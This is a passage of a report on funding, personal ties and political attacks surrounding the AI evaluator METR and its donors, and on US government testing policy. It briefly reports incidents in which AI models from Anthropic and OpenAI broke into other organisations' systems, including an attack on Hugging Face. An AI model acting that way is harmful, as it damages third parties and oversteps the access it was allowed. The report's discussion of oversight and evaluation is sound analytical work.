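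An earlier case fits Bass's pattern better than METR does today, because a donor with a very large stake in Anthropic also funded the charity that evaluated it. Sam Bankman-Fried led Anthropic's 2022 funding round, and his exchange FTX invested $500 million, about a sixth of the company's $3 billion valuation. That same year, the FTX Foundation gave $1.25 million to the Alignment Research Center, whose evaluation team later tested Claude.

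FTX, the donor, then collapsed for reasons unrelated to Anthropic, and the charity returned the grant. Fortune (2025) reported that the bankruptcy estate later sold its Anthropic shares for $884 million.

Moskovitz and Tuna could weaken the conflict-of-interest argument by having the foundation sell its Anthropic shares, as Beth Barnes of METR did with her OpenAI shares. Anthropic's listing created an open market for the shares, although holders from before the listing may have to wait until selling restrictions end. A foundation might keep the shares because they could pay for much more charity later, which is a reasonable aim, but it would then be choosing to keep the conflict of interest.

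### Holden Karnofsky

Holden Karnofsky has had roles at Open Philanthropy, METR and Anthropic. He co-founded and ran Open Philanthropy, and he sat on OpenAI's board from 2017 to 2021. By February 2025 he had joined Anthropic to work on safety, Fortune reported. He is married to Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and Dario Amodei's sister.

He has also advised METR without pay. METR disclosed on its *Holden Karnofsky* page that he is married to Anthropic's president and "has a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI via his spouse". His wife, Daniela Amodei, owns about 241.4 million Anthropic shares, which were worth about $23.5 billion at the close of the first day of trading. Like the other founders, she has pledged 80% of her shares to philanthropic causes, which would leave her with about $4.7 billion in shares at that price.

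METR's disclosure page mentioned the marriage, but its description of his job was out of date. In September 2025, seven months after the Fortune article, the page still described him as Director of AI Strategy at Open Philanthropy and did not mention that he worked at Anthropic. Readers would have thought METR's adviser was a grantmaker with a family interest in a company it assessed, when he was an employee of that company. METR now refuses even a $50 gift from an Anthropic engineer, and advice from an Anthropic employee seems at least as worrying.

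Even so, Karnofsky's influence over METR was probably modest. An adviser can suggest what to study and whom to hire, but does not sign the findings. METR didn't pay him, so he had no income to protect, and once he had left Open Philanthropy, he could not offer or withhold its grants. The possible conflict was greater earlier. He already had a family interest in Anthropic when Open Philanthropy recommended its grants to the Alignment Research Center in 2022 and to Apollo in 2023 and 2024, though this does not show that he decided any of them.

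Protos quoted a commenter who thought there would be a direct conflict "if any of Coefficient Giving's board members are large METR donors". The reasoning is sound, but nobody has shown that any of them are. Karnofsky's case mostly shows how few people are involved. He founded the field's largest grantmaker and is married to the president of a frontier developer, and both held those roles before most of today's evaluators existed.

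### How concentrated the funding is

Nobody publishes a complete account of AI safety funding, so every estimate of the network's share depends on what its author counts. Longterm Wiki's *Dustin Moskovitz* puts the couple's AI safety giving at $63.6 million in 2024, about 60% of all funding from outside the companies. The entry is unreliable. It describes $336 million as 12% of the couple's total giving, but it also puts that total at more than $4 billion, which would make the share about 8%. It also credits them with giving METR more than $10 million, which doesn't match METR's own list or the known grants.

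Open Philanthropy's progress report for 2024 gave a firmer figure of about $50 million for technical AI safety research, according to another version of the Longterm Wiki entry, which attributes the $63.6 million to secondary analyses. If $63.6 million was 60% of the total, the total was about $106 million, and $50 million would be 47% of it. The $50 million leaves out policy work, so the couple's share in 2024 was plausibly between a little under half and 60%. The share for the wider network, including SFF and Longview, must have been higher.

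Coefficient gave Redwood $36 million in November 2025 and Epoch about $26 million in 2026, while METR raised $71 million that apparently came from others. Coefficient's share of this $133 million is 47%, which is similar to the 2024 figure. The match is partly luck, because the sample has only three organisations and combines commitments to METR with grants to the other two.

METR's fundraising suggests that one donor no longer has to dominate funding. The $71 million it raised is more than Open Philanthropy is thought to have spent on the whole field in 2024. But an evaluator without METR's reputation would find it much harder to attract so many donors.

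Coefficient's spending is growing at the same time as its main donors' Anthropic stake. Berger told Smith that by September Coefficient had spent more than twice as much as in all of 2025 and was on course to give away $2 billion in the year. This doesn't prove that Anthropic's rise caused the increase, since Coefficient has other donors and the money may have come from old assets. But it is what one would expect if Bass were right about the first half of his loop.

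Anthropic's wealth may soon matter more than Moskovitz's. The company plans to put 5% of its shares into a new Anthropic Public Benefit Fund, subject to stockholders' approval. Counting earlier pledges by founders and employees, about a fifth of its stock will go to public benefit, according to the Los Angeles Times' *SpaceX, Anthropic plan to share wealth with the public* (2026). At the closing price on its first day of trading, that stake is worth $250 billion to $350 billion, and 0.1% of it would be several times METR's latest commitments.

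METR's rules would bar gifts from Anthropic's current employees. Money from a fund that Anthropic owns would be company funding, which METR has so far not taken. But an Anthropic employee's gift could still reach an evaluator through Coefficient. Smith describes Coefficient as a favourite of Anthropic's executives and expects it to be one of the two main channels for the new money. Berger rejected the idea that Coefficient would serve the company, saying "We're definitely not the Anthropic Foundation", and said he had little idea how much these donors would give.

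If he receives a lot of it, Bass's premature charge about METR could become accurate for much of the field. Evaluators would then rely on a grantmaker whose donors had made their fortunes at a company under evaluation. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) states that evaluators should not own shares in the company they assess or depend on it financially. An evaluator could easily avoid owning shares, but nobody could say for certain whether it was financially independent of the company.

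### Influence through shared beliefs

An evaluator can lean towards its donors' views even if no donor owns shares in an AI company. Most of the donors in this network believe that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, and so do many of the evaluators' founders.

The donors' concern about AI safety came before their shares in Anthropic. Berger said that his organisation became interested in AI safety about ten years ago, when many people thought the subject was strange. Anthropic held its first funding round in 2021, and several of its early investors had links with effective altruism and wanted to support its safety research. Concern about AI safety led some people both to invest in Anthropic and to give money to evaluators, which explains why the same names appear among investors and donors without anybody planning it.

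The evaluators are still not neutral. METR's stated mission is based on the expectation that AI systems will probably be able to do most of what humans can do, and that humanity could lose control of them. An organisation with that mission will study autonomous agents and rogue deployments, and will spend little time on whether hospital software treats some patients worse than others. A donor who shares the mission won't ask why. Donors' beliefs therefore influence which subjects get evaluators at all.

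Beliefs can also affect how people read an unclear result. METR estimated that Anthropic's pace of progress had doubled, but the true figure could have been 1.3 or 3 times. Readers will remember whichever figure fits their expectations about an explosion in AI research. If everyone who checks a draft expects an explosion, nobody may notice that its wording favors that view.

Grant renewal can reinforce this even if no donor makes a threat. If an evaluator reported every year that AI posed no serious danger, its donors would have less reason to keep funding it. Berger said Coefficient's early AI safety grants "have aged really well". He has good reason to say so, since evaluators he helped fund were ready when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. But a grantmaker that sees each new incident as proof of its foresight is more likely to give generously to people who find incidents.

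Hiring narrows the group further. METR employs former staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, according to Infobae's *Quién está detrás de METR* (2026). Bak-Coleman cites Rajiv Dattani, a METR board member and its former chief operating officer, who was also a founding adviser to Transluce. Coefficient states in its conflict policy that many of its team members have close personal ties to organisations that benefit from its grants.

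METR has also been open about its ties. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) quotes a METR report that mentions some employees' "strong social ties" to people at AI companies. The passage also says that METR works from Constellation, a shared research centre that hosts some of the companies' staff. Gyges notes that accountants would generally have a conflict of interest if they had lived with or dated the people they audit, and argues that METR itself would probably have to withdraw from assessing Anthropic if its staff had to meet auditors' standards.

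A researcher in this field may depend on the same few dozen people for jobs, grants and a social life. Publishing something that most of them think foolish would put these at risk, even if nobody mentioned money.

Friendship with Anthropic's staff should make an evaluator gentler, while fear of catastrophe should make it harsher, and outsiders can't tell which effect is stronger. METR also publishes results its donors may not welcome, such as its trial of AI coding tools. People who don't worry about losing control of AI have seldom learned how to test for it, so a rule against evaluators sharing their donors' beliefs would exclude most of the experts. Berger told Smith that many of Coefficient's staff come from outside effective altruism, but his example was a vaccine developer, which is weak evidence about the staff who choose AI grants.

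Unlike a shareholding, a shared belief won't appear in a tax filing and can't be sold. The practical way to test its influence is to have people with different beliefs and different funders examine the same evidence. Anthropic has partly set this up by giving deep access to both METR, which relies on donors, and Accenture, which Anthropic pays. Accenture has the more obvious financial conflict but no known stake in the idea that AI is about to escape human control. If the two teams examined the same system separately and agreed, neither the fee nor the shared belief would easily explain the result.

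## Political attacks on evaluators funded by effective altruists

Bass's post followed three years of political criticism of effective altruists in AI policy. The criticism began in 2023 with reports about congressional staff and later extended to a federal institute, a California bill and Anthropic. Politicians and the press began criticizing METR only after Amodei named it as a suitable embedded evaluator. By then critics had combined several complaints, some much better supported by evidence than others.

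### Policy staff and a federal institute

In October 2023 Brendan Bordelon reported in Politico that Open Philanthropy was funding AI policy staff in Washington through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit that pays the salaries of fellows in congressional offices and federal agencies. Some of the fellows worked for lawmakers who were writing AI rules. Bordelon noted Open Philanthropy's links to OpenAI and Anthropic. Critics told him that the policies Open Philanthropy's network favoured, such as licences for the most powerful models, would protect those companies from competition.

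Open Philanthropy publishes its grants, so the payments were easy to document, but influence was harder to show because a fellow's advice may not persuade a senator. Horizon responded that it did not steer its fellows towards particular policies.

In December 2023 Politico reported that RAND, which later became METR's partner in Project Canary, had helped shape President Biden's executive order on AI. Open Philanthropy had given RAND more than $15 million that year for work on AI and biosecurity. A single donor was paying for much of the advice on AI, though think tanks routinely advise governments.

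That same week, leading Republicans and Democrats on the House Science Committee wrote to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency setting up an AI Safety Institute. They were worried that NIST would fund outside research without an open competition, and RAND was reportedly one of the intended partners. They also complained that AI safety researchers mostly cited one another and seldom revised their findings after criticism from other experts. The second objection was better than most later ones because it concerned the quality of the work, and researchers could answer it by publishing their methods for outsiders to criticize.

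In March 2024, Sharon Goldman reported in VentureBeat that some NIST staff were threatening to resign over the expected appointment of Paul Christiano to the US AI Safety Institute. Christiano had founded the Alignment Research Center, where METR began. According to Goldman's unnamed sources, the staff feared that his links to effective altruism and longtermism, the view that improving the far future is a moral priority, would compromise the institute's objectivity.

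Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo made him the institute's head of AI safety in April, and no resignations became public. He had a strong technical record, having helped invent the method developers use to train chatbots on human feedback. His role as a trustee of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects part of the company's board, was a more concrete ground for concern. He gave up that position when he took the government job. Jason Matheny, RAND's chief executive, had left the same trust in December 2023 to avoid conflicts with RAND's policy work.

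METR got gentler treatment in these years. TIME's *Nobody Knows How to Safety-Test AI*, published the same month as Goldman's report, noted that former president Barack Obama had praised METR as a civil society organisation working on the problem. METR had 20 employees, and its work held little interest for people fighting over regulation.

### Dan Hendrycks and Gray Swan

SB 1047, a California bill, would have made developers of the largest models take precautions against catastrophic harm, and amended versions also required outside audits. One of its sponsors was the political arm of the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that Dan Hendrycks directs and Open Philanthropy had funded. In July 2024 the online publication Pirate Wires reported that Hendrycks had co-founded Gray Swan, a new company that sold tools for testing and protecting AI systems. Opponents of the bill accused him of promoting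 a law that would create customers for his own company.

Hendrycks responded by giving up his shares and staying on as an unpaid adviser. He challenged the venture capitalists who opposed the bill to do the same with their AI investments. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September, arguing that it regulated models based on their size and cost rather than the risks of their use.

This episode has the clearest evidence of a financial conflict. Hendrycks held shares in Gray Swan, whose market the bill would have enlarged, so the argument doesn't depend on guesses about donors or beliefs. The conflict doesn't show that the shares motivated him, because he had been warning about AI catastrophe before Gray Swan existed. He could remove the conflict quickly because he owned the shares himself.

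The conflict came from a company that sold services, not from a grant. Apollo Research is the closest equivalent among today's evaluators because, unlike METR, which has nothing to sell, it sells tools for monitoring AI agents and would gain if a law required companies to use them.

### David Sacks against Anthropic

David Sacks, a venture capitalist who became President Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, has made the longest-running attack. Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026), a partisan but useful collection of his statements, begins with a podcast in May 2025 in which Sacks accepted that job losses and a superintelligence beyond human control were legitimate worries. But he thought Anthropic was raising them "to a level that there's simply no evidence for" and suspected it had an agenda.

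Sacks described that agenda in October 2025, after Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark published an essay on why optimists about technology should also be afraid of it. On X, Sacks accused Anthropic of running a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture usually means that an industry gains control of the agency meant to regulate it, but Sacks meant that Anthropic was frightening governments into rules that only large companies could afford to follow. He also blamed the company for a rush of state laws that he said was hurting start-ups.

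MEXC's *CEO Anthropic membantah 'klaim tidak akurat' dari czar AI Trump David Sacks* summarises Amodei's published reply. He wrote that Anthropic sold to tens of thousands of start-ups and worked with hundreds of accelerators and venture capital firms, so damaging them would make no sense. He added that Anthropic had long preferred one federal standard to a patchwork of state laws. His point about customers answers only part of the charge, because Anthropic could gain from rules that help start-ups building products on Claude and burden those that compete with it by training their own models.

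LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman called Anthropic one of the good companies and disclosed that his investment firm owned part of it. Sacks replied that the real issue was Anthropic's plan to bring in "woke" AI and other regulation through Democratic states such as California.

Albergotti (2025) judged in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns* that Clark and Amodei "aren't faking it". He called the dispute a real disagreement about the technology, in which Sacks saw gradual improvement and Clark saw systems that might learn to improve themselves. Albergotti quoted the AI safety commentator Liron Shapira, who agreed that Anthropic's staff were worried but thought the company hypocritical for benefiting from presenting safety as a problem while still building the technology.

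Sacks has financial interests of his own. The New York Times reported in November 2025 that he had kept stakes in hundreds of companies with links to AI while advising the president. His spokeswoman denied that this was a conflict. His holdings don't make his argument wrong, just as Moskovitz's Anthropic shares don't make METR's measurements wrong, but it would be inconsistent to treat one as relevant and refuse to consider the other.

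In July 2026 Sacks also objected to labelling Chinese open-source models as products of intellectual property theft, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *David Sacks Warns Anthropic Doesn't Want Competition* (2026). He said the label would scare developers away. American companies such as the coding start-up Cursor had built on one of these models, Kimi K2.5. He also said Anthropic "doesn't want to have the competition".

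In August he attacked a plan for a federal testing body modelled on FINRA, the private organisation that polices American stockbrokers under government supervision. He said Amodei and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, were behind it. He called it a "DMV for AI", after the state offices where Americans queue for driving licences. He argued that models would wait in line for approval and China would win.

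Neither argument was about METR. Hassabis's support makes it harder to blame the plan on effective altruists, but it is still consistent with the claim that large companies want rules that suit them.

Sacks also shares some of the evaluators' concerns. In remarks that an account on X circulated in December 2026, he said his biggest worry was that a company would train a superintelligence to see itself as a new species, free to reject human instructions. Sacks and METR disagree about how urgent the danger is and who is causing it, but both think humans could lose control of AI.

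### September 2026

Amodei's essay appeared on 12 September, and within four days the New York Post published an account of METR's background. According to TheBlaze's *Anthropic entrusts its AI oversight to globalist cronies* (2026), which repeated the Post's findings, Christiano had been Amodei's housemate and his colleague at OpenAI. The Post also reported that Barnes had close ties to effective altruism as a student, and that METR's chief scientist and several of its staff came from the University of Oxford, which it described as a hub for the movement.

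TheBlaze called METR's roots "globalist" and said these connections created opportunities for bias, fraud and corruption, but it gave no example of a biased or fraudulent evaluation. It also reported that METR was about to spend eight weeks investigating four incidents in which Anthropic's models had broken into other organisations' systems. Anthropic probably would not have given METR that job if it wanted only praise, though the two agreed on the terms privately.

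Sacks also questioned METR's ties to people and investors linked to Anthropic, Infobae reported. Bass went furthest, writing that the same people "shuffle between organizations" in an "ideological monoculture" and that Anthropic would either slow American AI until China won or divide American society. His claim about Moskovitz's shares is weak in METR's case because nobody has found a grant to it from Moskovitz's foundation.

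Moskovitz and Berger replied about the shares. The Tarbell Center acknowledged that Coefficient had supplied most of its funding as of 2025, but according to Protos, the center maintains that donors do not control its journalism.

METR generally answers such attacks by saying that it refuses payment from AI companies and works for everyone else. Its president, Chris Painter, has described it as accountable to "the public and the public's well-being", according to Business Standard. The public has no formal way to hold METR to that purpose. Nobody outside METR elects its leaders, and readers who dislike a report can only criticise it.

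The criticism also reached readers with little interest in American party politics. El Destape, an Argentine news site, asked what independence means when METR takes no money from Anthropic but shares its professional circle and relies on Anthropic's models.

By October some critics were making a narrower argument. *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, a Reuters report published by CNA, noted experts' concern that Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own reviewers. This objection would apply even to an evaluator with no links to effective altruism. The day before the access was announced, METR had proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff and disclose redactions and limits on access, but that would not change who chooses the reviewers. The older charge also persisted, and in December Freedom Bunker was still presenting Sacks as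 having been right about Anthropic.

The table lists the main episodes and what the critics alleged in each.

| Date | Critic | Target | Main charge |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | Politico and the academics it quoted | Horizon's policy fellows | Shared ideology, and rules that favour large companies |
| December 2023 | House Science Committee members | NIST's plans for AI safety research | Research that outsiders had not tested |
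| March 2024 | Unnamed NIST staff | Paul Christiano | Ideology |
| July 2024 | Pirate Wires | Dan Hendrycks | Financial conflict |
| October 2025 | David Sacks | Anthropic | Rules that favour large companies |
| September 2026 | New York Post, TheBlaze | METR | Personal ties and ideology |
| September 2026 | Kevin Bass | METR, the Tarbell Center and their funders | All of these except untested research |

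Bass's post was persuasive partly because he treated all these charges as one. Someone who knows that Hendrycks owned shares in a testing company, or that Karnofsky is married to Anthropic's president, may easily believe that Anthropic pays METR, although neither fact shows it.

### Ideological uniformity

Plenty of evidence shows that people in this network share an outlook, and some of the best comes from academic critics who have little sympathy with Sacks. Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues (*First Monday*, 2024) studied the web forums, career advice, forecasting, research and prize competitions through which AI safety grew. They concluded that overlapping groups had become one community whose moral convictions and factual claims supported each other, and noted that its members had spread through companies, universities and policy organisations.

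Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who studies the harms of AI, and the philosopher Émile Torres made a broader attack in the same journal in 2024. They traced the ambition to build human-level AI to a group of ideologies that includes effective altruism and longtermism. They argued that companies use the language of safety to avoid accountability for systems that already hurt people. Deborah Raji, a researcher at Berkeley, had similarly objected in Politico's 2023 report that a focus on speculative dangers distracts lawmakers from bias, misinformation and threats to privacy.

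Critics on the left and right use some of the same evidence to support opposite policies. Sacks and Gebru both think Anthropic benefits when people fear powerful AI. Sacks concludes that governments should regulate less, while Gebru and Raji want governments to hold companies responsible for harms happening now.

Their charge is accurate about METR's choice of subject, since METR exists to study catastrophic risk, but less accurate about evaluators as a whole. Transluce works on mental health, for example, and the Center for Democracy and Technology works on digital rights. One organisation's narrow focus does little harm if others cover the rest. It does more harm when donors give generously to work on catastrophic risk and little to anything else, or when governments treat METR's subject as the whole of AI safety.

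Cotra (2026) agrees with METR's critics that the evidence is weak in some respects. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, she wrote in her own name, not METR's, that the science of loss-of-control risk was "nascent", with no settled methods for measuring whether models might try to undermine human control. She worried that talk of auditing companies was running ahead of that science, and that standards could not develop if people had to rely on opaque judgement. The House members had said much the same in 2023. Cotra proposed making more evidence public, which would let people outside the community check its conclusions whatever its members believe.

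The claims about Barnes's student friends and her colleagues' university may show where some of METR's staff came across effective altruism, but they aren't evidence that METR has measured anything wrongly. Oxford has about 26,000 students at any time, and most have nothing to do with the movement. A critic with evidence of bias could point to a badly designed test or a conclusion the data didn't support, as Nathan Witkin did when he criticised METR's best-known chart.

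### Financial conflict

Hendrycks's shares in Gray Swan are the clearest example of a financial conflict in these disputes, but the later attacks did not focus on the conflicts with the strongest evidence. Bass's post concentrates on METR and never mentions Apollo Research, whose known ties to Anthropic shareholders are stronger. METR was the politically useful target because Amodei had named it.

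Anthropic's test of independence covers both financial and operational dependence. METR does well on the financial part and much worse on the operational part. Critics who focus on Moskovitz's portfolio miss the stronger argument about operational dependence, which they could support with METR's own list of free tokens and past engagements.

### Personal ties

The Post's claim about the housemates is accurate, and the information was public long before 2026. When Open Philanthropy recommended a $30 million grant to OpenAI in 2017, it disclosed that two OpenAI employees, Dario Amodei and Christiano, lived in the same house as Holden Karnofsky, a grantmaker at Open Philanthropy. It also disclosed that Karnofsky was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela.

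This is strong evidence that the field's founders were close, and good evidence of a conflict of interest in that grant. It is weaker evidence about METR's current findings. Christiano ran the charity that housed METR's team until late 2023, but METR has had its own leadership since. For ties from Amodei's old house to influence a METR report in 2026, several people would each have to pass the favour along.

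Evaluators don't always favour former colleagues and can be harsh on them. Barnes told TIME that she left OpenAI in 2022 partly because she thought a neutral outside organisation should develop evaluations. She described herself as one of the company's most openly critical employees and said she would be more comfortable pushing for safety from outside. But her criticism was of OpenAI, so it is weaker evidence of how she would treat Anthropic, where many people who left OpenAI over similar disagreements had gone.

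Coefficient Giving relies on its conflict-of-interest policy to manage such relationships, and Open Philanthropy had published one by January 2025, well before the attacks on METR. The policy addresses the charge that the grantmaker hides its staff's ties, but not the objection that there are too many of them. If nearly everyone qualified to review a grant knows the applicants, a reviewer who wants to step aside may have no replacement.

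### Help for large companies

Sacks's charge of regulatory capture concerns Anthropic, but METR, which is funded partly by effective altruists, helped develop a practice that California later wrote into law. METR says it prototyped a way for developers to strengthen their safeguards as tests show their models becoming more capable, and that many companies have since adopted policies built on the idea. California's SB 53, which Anthropic endorsed in September 2025, then required large frontier developers to publish safety frameworks of this kind.

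That is influence, and whether it is also regulatory capture depends on who pays to comply with the rules. SB 53 places its heaviest duties on frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so most start-ups are exempt from them. This is strong evidence that the law was not designed to crush small rivals. But a company just over the limit must compete with Anthropic and Google while paying for the same paperwork from a much smaller budget.

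Mandatory testing before release would be harder to defend against Sacks's objection. There are few qualified evaluators, so a small company might wait months for an assessment while evaluators tested the models of companies they already knew. This could happen even if every evaluator were honest and no donor owned AI shares. Letting more kinds of organisation run the tests would shorten the queue, as would requiring tests only for the few most capable models.

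METR's findings don't fit the claim that its job is to spread fear on Anthropic's behalf. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026) agreed with the company that the catastrophic risk from its models as of 15 July was low, but also found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. METR would have had little reason to include the first conclusion if it were trying to alarm lawmakers, or the second if it were trying to please Anthropic.

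## Whether the attacks changed evaluators' standing with governments

No government has publicly withdrawn an official role from METR since the attacks of September 2026. Some White House officials distrust the best-known evaluators, but more for their closeness to AI companies than for their donors. American policy had already turned away from safety research more than a year before Kevin Bass's post, so the attacks cannot explain most of the change.

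METR lists four official roles. The table shows what each involves.

| Government | METR's role | What it gives METR | Known change since September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Member of a research consortium run by NIST | A seat among more than 200 organisations | None |
| California | Member of the state's Cybersecurity Task Force | A seat on an advisory body | None |
| United Kingdom | Partner of the AI Security Institute | Joint work and some funding | None |
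| European Union | Contractor to the European AI Office | A small part of its income | None |

None of these roles gives METR any power over a developer, so it had little formal authority to lose. The list is also weak evidence that nothing changed. METR gives no dates, and it still calls the NIST consortium by the name of an institute that the Trump administration renamed in 2025, so a role that lapsed quietly could stay on the list for months. Each government's actions on testing are better evidence.

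### The American testing centre

NIST set up the consortium in early 2024 to help the new US AI Safety Institute write guidance. Both the developers and their critics joined, so METR's membership did not mean that NIST had judged it independent.

In its 2025 public comment on the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, METR recommended that the federal government prepare to require reports on large training runs, outside oversight of developers' safety plans and stronger information security. It also wanted officials to measure how far the leading companies had automated their own research. The plan, published that July, supported evaluations but gave the government's own centre the leading role in testing for national security risks.

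By then the administration had turned the AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and shifted its focus from safety research towards standards and national security, The Next Web reports. It now favoured tests for cyberattacks and biological weapons. CAISI still covered METR's subject, the loss of human control over AI, by testing for autonomous behaviour that could be hard to control. But METR was no longer an obvious partner for a centre that could get models directly from their developers.

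In May 2026 CAISI signed testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). It already had agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. Developers often sent it versions with weaker safeguards so it could test for dangerous abilities. METR has sometimes received similar access, but CAISI could expect it from five companies.

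CAISI's own independence is open to question. Tech Policy Press points out that the centre depends on voluntary agreements and describes itself as industry's "primary point of contact" in the government. Taxpayers fund it, so it has no donors to please, but developers can end its access by withdrawing from these agreements, much as they can stop inviting METR.

In April the administration chose Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, as the centre's director, and the White House pushed him out after four days. His replacement, Chris Fall, resigned after a few months. The head of NIST has since been acting director.

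Burns's removal is the clearest sign that someone could lose an official position under Trump over a connection to Anthropic. But it happened five months before the attacks on METR, and it concerned a former Anthropic employee, not an organisation whose donors own Anthropic shares. The administration had been quarrelling with Anthropic since at least 2025, which is a simpler explanation for the removal than any objection to philanthropy.

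The centre has since weakened. N+'s *Preocupa Independencia de la División de EUA que Evalúa Seguridad*, which carries an Associated Press report, puts the centre's budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart receives. METR's $71 million in commitments would cover that budget for seven years. In August, Congress began asking why the centre had suddenly stopped publishing its findings about AI systems.

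In November two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had asked the centre's staff to report informally to one of its own offices (PBS News, *AP sources*, 2026). By then the centre had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. Critics feared that the White House could alter or suppress findings to please the technology industry. Others thought that being closer to the president might bring the centre more attention and money.

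The US government brought its own testers closer to the White House while they were publishing nothing. It would hardly have done so if it cared most about independent findings, so it seems less likely that concern about METR's independence was driving policy.

### What officials said about evaluators

The White House was already working with developers on a private framework for testing models before the attacks on METR. Fortune (2026) reported on 4 August that the White House had reviewed the framework with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and others but would not publish it. One critic called this "baffling". Outside evaluators could hardly show that they met the framework's standards without being able to read them.

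The best direct evidence of officials' attitudes is Curi's article *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (2026), published on 18 September, four days after Bass's post. She reported that some White House officials and AI executives saw the existing safety groups as too closely tied to the top AI companies, and that critics had singled out people at METR for their links to effective altruism.

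The ties she described were personal. One of the lead outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack is married to Paul Christiano, who had recently joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. METR said that he joined after the investigation had ended. A researcher had also just left Anthropic for METR. Neither tie depends on who funds METR.

Curi doesn't say how many officials held this view or whether any acted on it. The AI executives also have an interest in the matter, because a company that finds an evaluator too demanding would benefit if officials thought the evaluator was compromised.

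Some of the alternatives proposed at the time were no more independent. Elon Musk suggested that American and Chinese companies review one another's models, though they are competitors. A former Trump adviser proposed John Carmack, a video-game programmer. Curi also mentioned Booz Allen, a defence contractor that evaluates AI systems for its clients. A White House official told her that the companies understood what was required and should agree among themselves.

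### The White House accord

On 29 September President Trump and the leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) explains that "super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general. Each company promised four layers of control: safeguards on its models, an internal team to check them, an outside assessor, and a committee of independent directors to receive the results.

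The outside assessor is to judge whether the company's controls, monitoring and detection "are operating as intended", as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). That is a narrower question than whether a model is safe, because a company's controls could work as intended and still be weak.

Under the accord, the government doesn't appoint a common auditor or set a single testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. For now, the companies under assessment choose the assessor, and they will meet to write the standards and best practices. The signatories accepted that it "may make sense" to turn the steps into law later.

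The signatories didn't define independence. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects to this omission and adds that they didn't say who may do the assessments or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could therefore meet the same commitment with assessments of very different quality. Her firm sells AI assurance and would gain from a rule requiring accredited assessors, but anyone can check her point against the commitment's text.

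Desai argues, as one example, that a firm's objectivity deserves scrutiny if it helped design the controls under review. This is awkward for METR, which prototyped the kind of safety policy that many developers have since adopted and so sometimes assesses companies against commitments modelled on its own idea. That differs from designing a particular company's controls, and METR took no fee for the idea, but a strict auditing rule might still cover it. Such a rule would not cover a METR donor's shares in Anthropic unless it explicitly included them.

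As it stands, the accord would admit METR, Accenture, Booz Allen or Desai's firm. This is some evidence against the theory that the attacks damaged METR in Washington, since officials who wanted to exclude evaluators funded by effective altruists could easily have added a clause on funding or ideology two weeks after Bass's post. But they may have left one out because they wanted as few conditions on the companies as possible. CNBC reported that Trump praised the executives for their "tremendous self-policing".

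The companies then chose some of the organisations that critics had attacked. Anthropic gave METR its deepest access in October, under a pledge Amodei made before the accord. OpenAI's choices in November included METR and Apollo Research, and Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement plausibly meets the company's commitments under the accord. Neither company had to show the government that its choice met any test.

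On 3 December officials met the signatories to set dates. According to a Reuters report in the Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the White House said the companies had agreed to "hire an external auditor to monitor model safety" by the end of the year. They will also aim to have a board committee review compliance by 31 January 2027. The White House did not name an auditor.

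The new wording differs from the accord's in two ways that could matter to METR. The accord allowed an "auditor or evaluator", and METR has avoided claiming to be an auditor. The new wording also requires companies to "hire" someone, while METR takes no payment for its assessments. Nobody has said that an unpaid evaluator fails to qualify, and the change may only be loose drafting. But if officials read the commitment strictly, a debate about METR's independence could lead to its exclusion for refusing company money.

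The task force behind these dates had adopted its charter on 15 October, which started a 120-day period that ends in mid-February. Gold (2026) reported in *White House's AI task force gets to work* that the task force had commissioned a study of AI risk from the president's science advisers. One of the study's three subjects is "model control and accountability", which is close to what METR studies. Whether the advisers use METR's work in their report will be better evidence of METR's standing than the accord is.

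### Congress

Bass wanted Congress to investigate METR's funding, but by early December no committee had publicly opened an investigation and no hearing had focused on METR's donors. Members' questions in August were about the government's own centre. The nearest precedent is still the letter that House Science Committee members sent to NIST in 2023 about the quality of AI safety research.

The November elections made an investigation on Bass's terms less likely. Democrats will control both chambers from January, with margins of at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). The roundup describes plans for oversight of AI companies, data centres, Nvidia and the White House's links to industry, but doesn't list evaluators' donors as a subject. Democrats have less reason than Republicans to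 pursue a charge that David Sacks helped to spread, although academics on the left have criticised the same network.

Some Democrats want outside checks with legal force. Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts representative, is rewriting a bill called the FRONTIER Act, and the new version would add disclosure and audit requirements for recursive self-improvement, Politico reported. METR published the best-known outside assessment of that subject in November. Its 2025 comment had asked the government to measure the automation of AI research, so METR's agenda has come closer to law since the attacks began. Trahan may have got the idea elsewhere, since Anthropic and OpenAI have both discussed the subject publicly for months.

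Trahan may advance the bill without Jay Obernolte, its Republican co-author, who hasn't agreed to the changes. Whether METR could do the audits would depend on how the bill defines an independent auditor, and the published accounts of the rewrite don't mention a definition.

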